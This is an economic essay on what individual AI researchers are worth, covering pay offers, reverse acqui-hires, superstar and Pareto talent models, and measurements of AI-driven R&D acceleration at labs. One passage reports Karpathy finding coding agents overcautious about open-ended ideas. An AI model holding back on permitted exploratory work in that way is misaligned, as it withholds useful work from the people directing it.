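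Measuring the effect of losing a researcher would also require departures that researchers did not choose. Few AI researchers die young, but many work in the United States on visas that the government has for years allocated by lottery, and some who lost the lottery have had to leave their jobs. Noncompete clauses could help too. They are void in California, but in Britain they can stop a researcher from joining a rival for months, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used them for up to a year. During that time the old laboratory has lost the researcher but no rival has gained them, so the effect of the loss can be measured separately from the effect of the gain.

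Laboratories are unlikely to publish such records. Outsiders could start with contributor lists like DeepSeek's, which mark former employees, then follow those people to their next employers and see where later methods came from. But the lists don't show how much compute each team had, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a team slowed down because it lost its best researcher or because it lost its GPUs.

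## What researchers' pay shows about their value

A laboratory's pay offers give some idea of what it expects to lose if a researcher leaves. No laboratory publishes an estimate of that loss. Employers have a good reason to estimate it carefully, because they are spending their own money. But pay also depends on what rivals bid and on how much money the researcher's decisions affect, so someone who earns a hundred times as much as a colleague may be only slightly better.

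### From postdocs to superstars

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of annual pay: about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, around $1 million for an ordinary researcher at a frontier lab, and over $30 million for the most sought-after researchers, about 600 times the postdoc's pay. The evidence is weaker for the higher figures. The postdoc figure comes from government data, the ordinary lab figure from a website that collects salaries, and the superstar figure from news reports.

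The best measured figures are older. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes a study that linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau records of their earnings over two decades. In industry, the earnings of the top 1% rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars. In universities, they rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The top 1% in industry therefore went from earning about twice as much as the top 1% in universities to about five times as much.

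The best industrial researchers are unlikely to have become three times as able over that period. Their work became more valuable to their employers, particularly after AlexNet, and some of the best academics moved to industry and raised the average there. The same study found that researchers who left universities for good earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. They also published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained many more patents. Changing employers doesn't make people 63% more able, so at least that much of a typical pay gap between the two sectors comes from the employer.

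### Meta's offers in 2025

The largest figures in the news are offers, and outsiders rarely learn whether anyone received the money. In the summer of 2025, after Llama 4 disappointed developers, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began recruiting from rivals. Oneindia reported that Meta contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and that at least ten joined. It also reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down $125 million and then accepted $250 million, with $100 million guaranteed in the first year.

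The most famous offer went to Andrew Tulloch, who spent 11 years at Meta, moved to OpenAI in 2023, and later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to the Wall Street Journal, Zuckerberg tried to buy the company, and when Murati refused, he approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. The Journal, as quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, valued Tulloch's package at up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Tulloch declined, and none of his colleagues left at that point.

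Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the Journal's report "inaccurate and ridiculous", according to Gizmodo. Even by the Journal's account, $1.5 billion was a maximum that assumed top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. The offer also had to compensate Tulloch for shares in his own start-up that he might have given up. So part of any such figure pays for a stake in a company rather than for the researcher's work.

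A few months later, in October 2025, Tulloch joined Meta after all. Reuters reported his former company's explanation that he left "for personal reasons". 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) says that his pay at Meta was never made public. He announced his departure on 9 September 2026, after about eleven months. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that he had delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant, and that his reason was unclear.

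If Meta had paid him $1.5 billion in equal instalments over six years, he would have collected about $230 million. There is no public evidence that he did. His case can show what Meta was reportedly willing to promise, but not what he earned.

### Buying the people without the company

Companies have paid much larger sums for whole groups. In an ordinary acqui-hire, a company buys another mainly to get its staff. Since 2024 large technology companies have mostly used a variant called the reverse acqui-hire, in which the buyer hires the founders and the staff it wants and pays the start-up for a licence to its technology, without buying the company. The rest of the start-up continues as a separate business. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this gives the buyer most of what an acquisition would and often leaves the remaining business severely weakened.

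Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI in March 2024 is the clearest example, because the American Action Forum breaks down the payments. Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and 70 of its employees, and paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. That comes to about $9 million for each employee who moved, but Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, and Microsoft paid its new staff separately.

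Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June and hired its founders and about two thirds of its staff. The table lists the other large deals. Most of the amounts come from the newsletter VC Signals, which puts the total from 2023 to 2025 at over $40 billion.

| Date | Buyer and start-up | Reported amount | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft, Inflection AI | $650 million | Founders, 70 employees, a licence, a promise not to sue |
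| August 2024 | Google, Character.AI | $2.7 billion | Founders, several colleagues, a non-exclusive licence |
| June 2025 | Meta, Scale AI | $14.3 billion | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and 49% of the company |
| July 2025 | Google, Windsurf | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, research staff, a licence |
| December 2025 | Nvidia, Groq | $20 billion | Chief executive, most senior leaders, a non-exclusive licence |
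| August 2026 | Google, Mechanize | Over $1.5 billion (proposed) | Staff and technology |

Some of these sums are very poor measures of what researchers are worth, because the money also bought other things. Meta got almost half of Scale AI, a data company with its own customers, and Nvidia got the use of technology from Groq, a competing chip designer, as well as its engineers. The Mechanize proposal comes closer to a price for talent. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, reported that Google was in talks with the company, which trains AI agents to write software. At $1.5 billion for about 35 people, the price would be roughly $43 million each, although Google also wanted the technology (SiliconANGLE, *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal*, 2026).

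Buyers may also pay extra to avoid merger review. In the United States, a company making a large enough acquisition has to notify the government and then wait. Hiring a team and licensing its technology often doesn't trigger that review, as Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) explains. Investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion three months before Nvidia paid almost three times as much. Shannon (2026), in *Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech*, argues that Nvidia chose this structure to bypass merger review and its delays. If so, Nvidia paid part of the premium for speed, and that part doesn't reflect how good Groq's engineers are.

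The advantage may not last. According to LexisNexis, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine these deals, though regulators had not yet undone any of them. In February, Elizabeth Warren and two other senators called for investigations (Elizabeth Warren's Senate office, 2026). In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department was looking into the largest of the deals.

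### What Google bought from Character.AI

Character.AI is the only case where we know what the rest of the company later sold for. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded it in 2021 to offer chatbots that play real or fictional characters. Investors once valued it at a billion dollars. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion, rehired both founders and several of their colleagues, and received a non-exclusive licence.

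Google did not pay for the app, the brand, the users, or the sole right to the models. Families whose teenage children had died or harmed themselves after using the chatbots still sued both companies, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that both were settling. The deal also could not guarantee that the founders would stay. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after he returned to Google.

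Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) adds in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had struggled to bring in revenue. The previous chief executive had just left to become Disney's chief technology officer, and Disney offered $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence of its own.

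The auction ended on 2 December. According to Character.ai's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won its licence. Only $24.7 million of the larger bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and the sale covers 21 million user accounts. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

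The two bids come to about $52 million, or 2% of what Google paid. The licence was probably worth a good deal more in 2024 than a similar one was to Disney in 2026, so the people probably accounted for less than the other 98%. By 2026 the models were two years older, the lawsuits had scared off buyers, and the company had lost the people most likely to improve it. Still, investors had earlier valued the entire company, founders included, at only a billion dollars, so Google almost certainly paid more than a billion for the staff and for getting them quickly.

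Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, calls the deal a total failure. That may be too harsh, because he considers what became of the start-up and how briefly Shazeer stayed, but not what Shazeer did for Gemini while he was there. Google's parent company was worth roughly $4.5 trillion in the summer of 2026, judging by the fall in its shares when Jeff Dean left. If Shazeer and his colleagues raised that value by even 0.06%, Google got its money back.

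### The superstar effect

That calculation is an example of what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability produce large differences in pay. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, a little over 1% of his time, but few people remember who came second. Epoch AI estimates that Taylor Swift earned $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025 and other extremely popular singers closer to $5–25 million, though hardly anyone would say she sings several times better.

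The effect needs two conditions. First, one person's work must be able to reach a large market. A film actor's performance costs no more to make if another million people watch it, whereas a plumber can mend only one sink at a time. Accordingly, actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for their occupation, while truck drivers at the 90th percentile earn only 1.4 times theirs. Second, employers can't easily replace a star with several less able people. If they could, they would hire the cheaper people instead, and pay would rise roughly in proportion to ability.

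Frontier labs seem to meet the first condition easily, since nearly a billion people use ChatGPT and a few underlying models serve all of them. The second is more debatable. Epoch AI argues that a lab has too little compute to test every idea, so hiring more researchers can't make up for lacking one who knows which experiments to run. In its example, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights.

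The last step depends on how alike the very good researchers are. If each has an independent 20% chance of learning something from each experiment, two of them together would learn from 36% of the experiments (1 − 0.8²), or 3.6 out of ten, and would beat the superstar. Epoch AI's conclusion holds up better if the researchers choose the experiments instead of interpreting them. Two people who split ten experiments and succeed a fifth of the time still average two successes, however independently they think, unless they improve each other's choices by arguing about them.

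On that reading, we can work out what the superstar is worth. If each experiment costs $10 million, a very good researcher needs 15 experiments to get the three insights that the superstar gets from ten. The superstar saves $50 million. More generally, if the very good researcher has a success rate of *q* and the superstar *Q*, and the lab spends *B* on the experiments that one of them directs, the most it should add to the superstar's pay is

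$$B\left(\frac{Q}{q}-1\right)$$

With *B* at $100 million and *Q*/*q* at 1.5, the superstar is worth an extra $50 million. If the very good researcher earns $1 million, the superstar could earn 51 times as much for being one and a half times as good. At a start-up with a budget of $1 million, the same person would be worth only an extra $500,000. The value of a given difference in ability grows in proportion to the budget, which explains why the offers grew so fast once companies began to spend billions on chips.

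### Other reasons to pay so much

Labs may pay researchers partly for knowing which experiments have already failed at a rival. Knowing about ten failed experiments that cost $10 million each would be worth up to $100 million to a lab that was about to try the same things. But everyone on the old team may know the same results, so this part of the pay rewards having worked in a particular place. It should also shrink as methods change.

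Many top researchers are also managers. Epoch AI mentions Noam Brown, a leading researcher on reasoning models who has described himself as a manager at OpenAI. Someone who makes a team of 50 people 10% more productive adds as much as five more people would. This takes skill, but the same 10% gain on a team of five would add only half a person's work, so a good part of the value comes from the position.

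Rivalry can push pay above what a researcher contributes, because hiring from a close competitor strengthens one lab and weakens the other. When Google hired Windsurf's leaders after OpenAI's plan to buy the company fell through, it also kept them from a rival. Companies may also believe that the winner of the race to automate work will earn trillions of dollars a year. If the prize is $10 trillion, a hire that raises a lab's chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $1 billion. Epoch AI compares this spending to that of high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade a fraction of a second sooner, with almost no benefit to society.

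Labs may be wrong about how much researchers differ. Nobody has a good way to measure a researcher's quality on large projects with vague goals, and in an auction the bidder who overestimates most tends to win. Suppose five companies each make an unbiased estimate of a researcher's value, with a typical error of 50%. On average, the highest estimate will be about 58% too high. Meta had released competitive models by September 2026, which may mean its hiring was worth the money, but it had also spent enormous amounts on chips.

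### How much of the gap is ability

Deitke's reported first-year guarantee of $100 million is a hundred times the $1 million that an ordinary researcher at a frontier lab earns. We can use the formula in reverse to find how much better someone has to be before a lab should pay that much.

| Yearly cost of the experiments the researcher directs | Advantage needed to justify $100 million instead of $1 million |
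|---|---|
| $10 million | 10.9 times as many successes per experiment |
| $100 million | 2.0 times |
| $1 billion | 1.1 times |

For someone who directs $100 million of experiments, then, a hundredfold gap in pay is consistent with being about twice as good. If secrets, rivalry or an overoptimistic bid explain part of the pay, the advantage needed to explain the rest is smaller still. The true advantage could also be larger than the table implies, because an employer that faces little competition can pay a researcher much less than they are worth to it. At universities, for example, professors estimate that the productive people in a field are about 30 times as productive as the unproductive ones, but salaries vary far less.

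The distribution of pay doesn't help much either in distinguishing a superstar effect from large differences in ability, because both predict much the same curve. If research takes several skills that multiply together, as in Shockley's account of who publishes most, ability would be lognormal and pay would be heavy-tailed even without a superstar effect.

A hundredfold pay gap between researchers in the same laboratory reasonably suggests a gap in ability of about twofold, and quite possibly less. The gap in ability could be tenfold among people who use little compute, but pay alone gives no good reason to believe it is a hundredfold. Comparing a postdoc's pay with a superstar's is even less informative, because much of that gap comes from the employer and the stage of career. These estimates affect predictions about automated research, because if ability differed as much as pay, AI systems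 that matched a top researcher would speed up progress far more than systems that matched an average one. If the superstar effect explains most of the pay gap, they might not speed it up very much more.

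## The value of one more researcher

A lab that wants to grow needs to know how much faster AI would advance with one more person working on it. Pay doesn't measure this, because it reflects what a lab will bid for a particular person. The speedup depends on how people's contributions combine, who is still available to join, and whether the newcomer will have any chips to work with.

### Sums and maximums

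Suppose progress is the sum of everyone's contributions, and a newcomer's contribution is drawn from the same Pareto distribution as everyone else's. The expected gain from adding the newcomer is then the mean of the distribution, *m*α/(α − 1), where *m* is the smallest possible contribution. The median is *m* × 2^(1/α). At α = 2 the mean is 2*m* and the median 1.41*m*. At α = 1.5 they are 3*m* and 1.59*m*, so the mean is almost twice the median, and about four out of five newcomers contribute less than the mean. A lab that estimated the value of its next hire from the median contribution of its past hires would therefore hire too few people.

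Now suppose only the best idea counts, because everybody adopts it and drops the others. The expected best of *n* draws is roughly

$$m\,\Gamma\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) n^{1/\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant here that doesn't depend on *n*. Doubling the number of draws therefore raises the expected best by 41% at α = 2 and by 59% at α = 1.5. With a bell curve it would hardly rise. The tallest of 200 men is typically less than 2 cm taller than the tallest of 100.

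The 41% gain comes from adding 100 researchers, so the gain per person is small. At α = 2, the best idea among 100 researchers is worth about 17.7*m* on average, and the 101st researcher raises that by 0.09*m*. If everyone's contributions were summed, the same person would add 2*m* on average, about 23 times as much. When only the best idea counts, the 101st researcher has a 1 in 101 chance of having it and otherwise changes nothing.

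AI research includes both work where contributions add up and work where only the best one counts. Small improvements to data, code and training settings stack, though imperfectly, so they are closer to the first kind. The search for a replacement for the transformer is closer to the second, since the field will probably settle on one. Even if all researchers are equally good, when the value of ideas is heavy-tailed, another researcher brings another chance at an unusually valuable idea.

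### Who is left to hire

A new researcher is probably not a random draw from the people who could do AI research, because the field pays very well and many of those who would be best at it may already work there.

In the extreme case, a field recruits people strictly in order of ability. Doubling its size then multiplies its total ability by 2^(1 − 1/α), by the Pareto formula for the top fraction's share. That is a gain of 41% at α = 2 but only 26% at α = 1.5. A heavier tail makes growth less valuable here because the people who joined early account for more of the total. The expected best doesn't rise, because the best person joined first. The next recruit has (α − 1)/α of the average member's ability, which is half at α = 2 and a third at α = 1.5.

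A heavy tail of talent is a reason to expand a field only if the field is bad at spotting that talent. AI surely spots some talent and misses some. Some of its best people were recently working on something else, and Keller Jordan developed Muon without a job at a frontier lab. But I would not expect the next thousand recruits to be as good, on average, as the last thousand, and labs should not budget as if they will be.

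### The duplication exponent

Even an equally able newcomer may add less than the average, because people working at the same time often try the same things. The economist Charles Jones allowed for this in a 1995 model of how research produces ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it for AI as

$$\dot{A} = \delta\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where *A* is the level of AI technology, the dot marks its rate of improvement, *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. The duplication exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1. At λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. At λ = 0.5, it brings 41% more. The next researcher adds λ times what the average researcher contributes. A newcomer who adds 4 units of progress where the average researcher has contributed 10 implies a λ of 0.4.

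The other exponent, β, describes how ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. AI researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data or correct the balance between model size and data only once. Better coordination could reduce duplicated research, but it can't bring back easy ideas already found.

Nobody has a good figure for λ in AI. Tadepalli points out that data on AI progress can reveal it only in combination with the other exponents. λ is probably lower for the field as a whole than within a single lab, because labs keep their failed experiments secret and so repeat one another's. A lab may still be right to repeat a rival's secret work, since it needs the result and can't get it any other way, but the duplicated effort is a waste for the field.

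### Chips for the experiments

A researcher with an idea needs compute to test it. Frontier labs spend most of their development compute on testing ideas and related work instead of on the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's. (Z.ai is the company also known as Zhipu AI.)

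OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute, so roughly $4.5 billion went on something other than final training runs. Some of that paid for generating training data and for models that OpenAI never released, so experiments alone cost less. Epoch AI based the OpenAI estimate on documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. It also guessed that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years.

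Spending so much on experiments suggests that labs have more ideas than they can test, but it doesn't say how well extra people could make up for scarce chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure that from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They combined researchers *L* and research compute *K* into effective research effort with a standard formula, shown here with equal weights:

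$$F=\left(\tfrac12K^{\rho}+\tfrac12L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

σ is the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, a lab can largely replace one input with the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much the other can add, and at 0 the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The table shows how *F* changes when a lab gets more researchers but no more chips.

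| σ | Twice the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47x | 330x |
| 1 | 1.41x | 32x |
| 0.5 | 1.33x | 2x |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, at 2.58 in one version of their model and about zero in the other. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the labs shifted their spending towards it, which makes compute look like a substitute for researchers. But models also grew, so an experiment at close to full size became more expensive relative to wages. When they counted those experiments instead of raw compute, they got the estimate of about zero.

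I trust the second estimate less because Whitfill and Wu had no data on each lab's research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, a problem they partly acknowledge. That assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, so the estimate depends only on how headcount changed. They also have only 27 observations, and headcount includes sales and office staff. The question is open, and the table shows why it matters more for AI workers than for people. The top three rows are nearly the same for a lab that is doubling its staff, but they differ by a factor of more than 100 for a lab that can suddenly run a thousand times as many AI researchers.

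For modest changes, a middle value for the exponent is good enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for thinking work, because labour makes up about 70% of American research spending. AI research needs more equipment than most research does, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, according to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). With an exponent of 0.55, doubling a lab's researchers without adding chips speeds up its progress by 46%, and the next researcher adds 55% as much as the average researcher.

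### Research taste

When chips are scarce, research taste matters more than the number of people with suggestions.

Suppose 100 researchers each bring one idea, the values of the ideas follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and minimum value *m*, and the lab can test only ten. If it picks at random, the ten ideas are worth 20*m* on average. With perfect taste it picks the ten best, which are worth about 63*m*. If the lab hires another 100 researchers, picking at random still yields 20*m* on average, because the new ideas come from the same distribution, but perfect taste now yields about 89*m*.

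In this example, good taste adds 43*m*, while doubling the staff adds only 26*m* even when the lab already has perfect taste. Extra ideas add nothing without some way to rank them, and the best-of-*n* formula assumes that somebody recognises the best one. This is hard to do, as NeurIPS reviewers showed when they could not predict which accepted papers would be cited.

### Apples out of reach

The formulas so far let a large enough number of weak researchers replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that on this logic some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. Cunningham and Shetty avoid this by treating discoveries as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while AI agents can reach only those below a certain height. If *h* is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share left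 on the tree is

$$h\,e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-h)\,e^{-r_Hx_H}$$

where *x* is spending, *r* is how fast each dollar finds apples, and the subscripts H and A stand for humans and agents. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, agents can reach 40 of them, and a dollar spent on agents buys ten times the search speed of a dollar spent on people (*r* is 1 per million dollars for agents and 0.1 for people).

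| Spending | Apples left if only agents pick | Apples left if only people pick |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 74.7 | 90.5 |
| $2 million | 65.4 | 81.9 |
| $3 million | 62.0 | 74.1 |
| $4 million | 60.7 | 67.0 |
| $6 million | 60.1 | 54.9 |

Agents pick 25 apples with the first million dollars and about one with the fourth. They are as good as before, but the branches they search are nearly bare, and no amount of money will get them below 60. People overtake them soon after $5 million. The best plan is to spend about $1.8 million on agents and the rest on people. At that point, another dollar picks as many apples whether it is spent on agents or people.

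Human researchers also bring diminishing returns. A lab that hires ten more people with the same training, who know the same tricks from the same papers, will get less from each of them. After a lab has spent $4 million on agents, another $1 million of agents would pick about half an apple, while $1 million spent on people who can reach the whole tree would get nearly six.

The model is deliberately simple, ignoring compute and assuming that picking one apple never causes others to grow. Cunningham and Shetty accept that in reality a human discovery gives agents new things to optimise. The transformer did this on a huge scale and Muon on a small one, since later speedrun records improved Muon. A person with a long reach may therefore be worth more than the model implies.

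### Seven hundred changes

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work on his code for training a small language model. The agent repeatedly changed the code, trained the model for about five minutes on one GPU, and kept the change if the loss improved. According to Cunningham and Shetty, it tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. Together, those 20 cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, or a little over half a percent each on average.

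Karpathy had worked on this code for a long time and had missed these improvements, so an expert's code still had room for improvement. But the improvements left were very easy ones. The agent adjusted constants in the optimizer and added a scaling factor, and some of the changes that "worked" only altered the random seed, so they helped by luck. Karpathy said the run was not ground-breaking research yet, and he found agents overcautious about open-ended ideas.

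The agent's hit rate was about 3%. That would be unaffordable if each experiment cost millions of dollars, but 700 five-minute runs take about 58 hours on one GPU, which costs about $200 at the price Gundlach uses. Research taste is worth little when testing is this cheap. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to do well at work with quick feedback, such as improving prompts, and worse at pretraining, where testing a change takes a long, expensive run.

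A two-day run can't show where the agent would have got stuck. The nanoGPT speedrun gives better evidence of a limit, since two improvements found with AI help cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%, compared with 21% for Muon. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could advance an optimisation problem by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work, and that running them a second time would not double the gain. Those agents date from the spring of 2026, and newer models get further. On this account, each new generation finds improvements that earlier ones couldn't, so progress comes in jumps, although releases are now so frequent that the jumps would look like a smooth line.

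### Copying the best researcher

The best human researchers already have jobs, so the next person hired is usually worse. AI removes that limit, because a company with one very good AI researcher can run thousands of copies of it. Whether copying a top researcher is much better than copying an average one depends on which of the models above is right.

Suppose the top researcher is twice as good as the average one, which is roughly what the pay gap within a lab suggests. In Jones's equation, 1,000 copies of the top researcher then equal 2,000 copies of the average one. At λ = 0.5, they make progress 41% faster than 1,000 average copies would, and a company could get the same speedup by buying more chips and running more average copies. In the apple tree analogy, running more average copies wouldn't be enough. If average copies can reach 40 apples and top copies can reach 70, any number of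 average copies will pick at most 40.

Copies of one model may also duplicate one another's work more than people do, because they share the same training. A thousand people with different educations bring something like a thousand separate draws, but if a thousand copies keep proposing the same experiments, *n* in the best-of-*n* formula is much smaller than 1,000.

Tadepalli's model separates the number of AI workers from what they can do. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more research on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability gains increase the share of tasks it can perform. Neither can replace the other for long. If AI can do a share *f* of research tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can multiply the output of a fixed group of people by at most

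$$(1-f)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

σ describes how well one research task can substitute for another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6x when AI does half the tasks and about 370x when it does 90%. Reaching the ceiling requires enough chips to run all the AI workers, and the model leaves out the chips they would need for experiments.

Tadepalli then asks whether AI research could speed itself up indefinitely without more people or chips. Gains in capability and efficiency would both have to exceed a threshold of 1. He estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges are wide and include values below 1. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations, so the answer remains very uncertain.

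The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) presents a related result in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. If machines account for 40% of research spending, making them 10% better at the tasks they already do speeds up progress by about 4%. Their share of spending shrinks as they improve, because tasks that still need people take up more of the budget. Making an already capable AI better at the same research tasks therefore brings smaller and smaller gains unless it also learns new ones.

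### What the laboratories have seen

The frontier labs now have enough AI workers for these effects to show up in their own progress. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

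On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI, as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This conflicts less with the October finding than it seems to. AI could do much of the work on each new model while scarce chips and human decisions kept the overall pace about the same. The lab had also released newer models between the two statements. A safety team that found acceleration would probably have had to recommend stronger precautions, while an executive in an interview has reason to sound optimistic. I put more weight on the October finding because it was based on a measurement.

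Anthropic's experience has been different. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the subject. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on a combined index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

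Tadepalli's objection, however, concerns experiment compute, not training compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong reason to buy them more chips. Suppose researchers become twice as productive and the company doubles its experiment compute to match. Progress doubles, but under Greenblatt's exponents 45% of that gain comes from the chips. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share at Anthropic is under half.

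Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. By the same exponents, eight times as much research labour would have sped up progress 3.1 times even with no extra chips. The measured speedup of 1.9 times corresponds to at most 3.2 times as much labour, and less if chips contributed. Much of the extra code evidently did not go into better models, or replaced work that had never been the bottleneck.

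### Where one more person matters most

An ordinary hire who is just good enough to get in (half the average at α = 2) and has to share the existing chips (55% of the average) contributes about 28% as much as the average researcher. At α = 1.5 the figure is about 18%. Hiring them may still be worthwhile. In a lab of 1,000 researchers whose yearly progress is worth $10 billion, the average contribution is $10 million, and 28% of that is $2.8 million, well above the roughly $1 million an ordinary researcher earns. A lab can therefore gain from hiring rapidly even when returns diminish steeply.

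People who direct a lot of compute can be worth far more. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Someone who made a tenth of that go 1% further, by choosing better experiments or keeping chips from sitting idle, would save $50 million a year. Both engineers and inventors can do this. That figure is right only if nobody else would have found the saving. If a colleague would have found it three months later, the value falls to about $12.5 million.

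Neglected subjects are the other good bet. At λ = 0.5, the next person to join a group of 10 adds ten times as much as the next person to join a group of 1,000, if the two subjects are equally promising. So the smaller subject needs to be only a tenth as promising to be an equally good choice. The people who kept working on neural networks in the early 2000s were in this position, but so were people who spent those years on ideas that led nowhere, and a newcomer can't tell in advance which group they are joining. The bet therefore makes more sense for a funder who can back many such people than for a researcher with one career.

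Prospects are worst for people who would apply known techniques in a crowded area where results come back quickly. They would be looking for easy improvements and competing with an agent that can try 700 changes in a weekend for $200. A few years ago, the speedrun was an excellent way for such people to contribute. Now they would do better to look for a problem where each test is expensive, or where nobody has yet worked out what to test.
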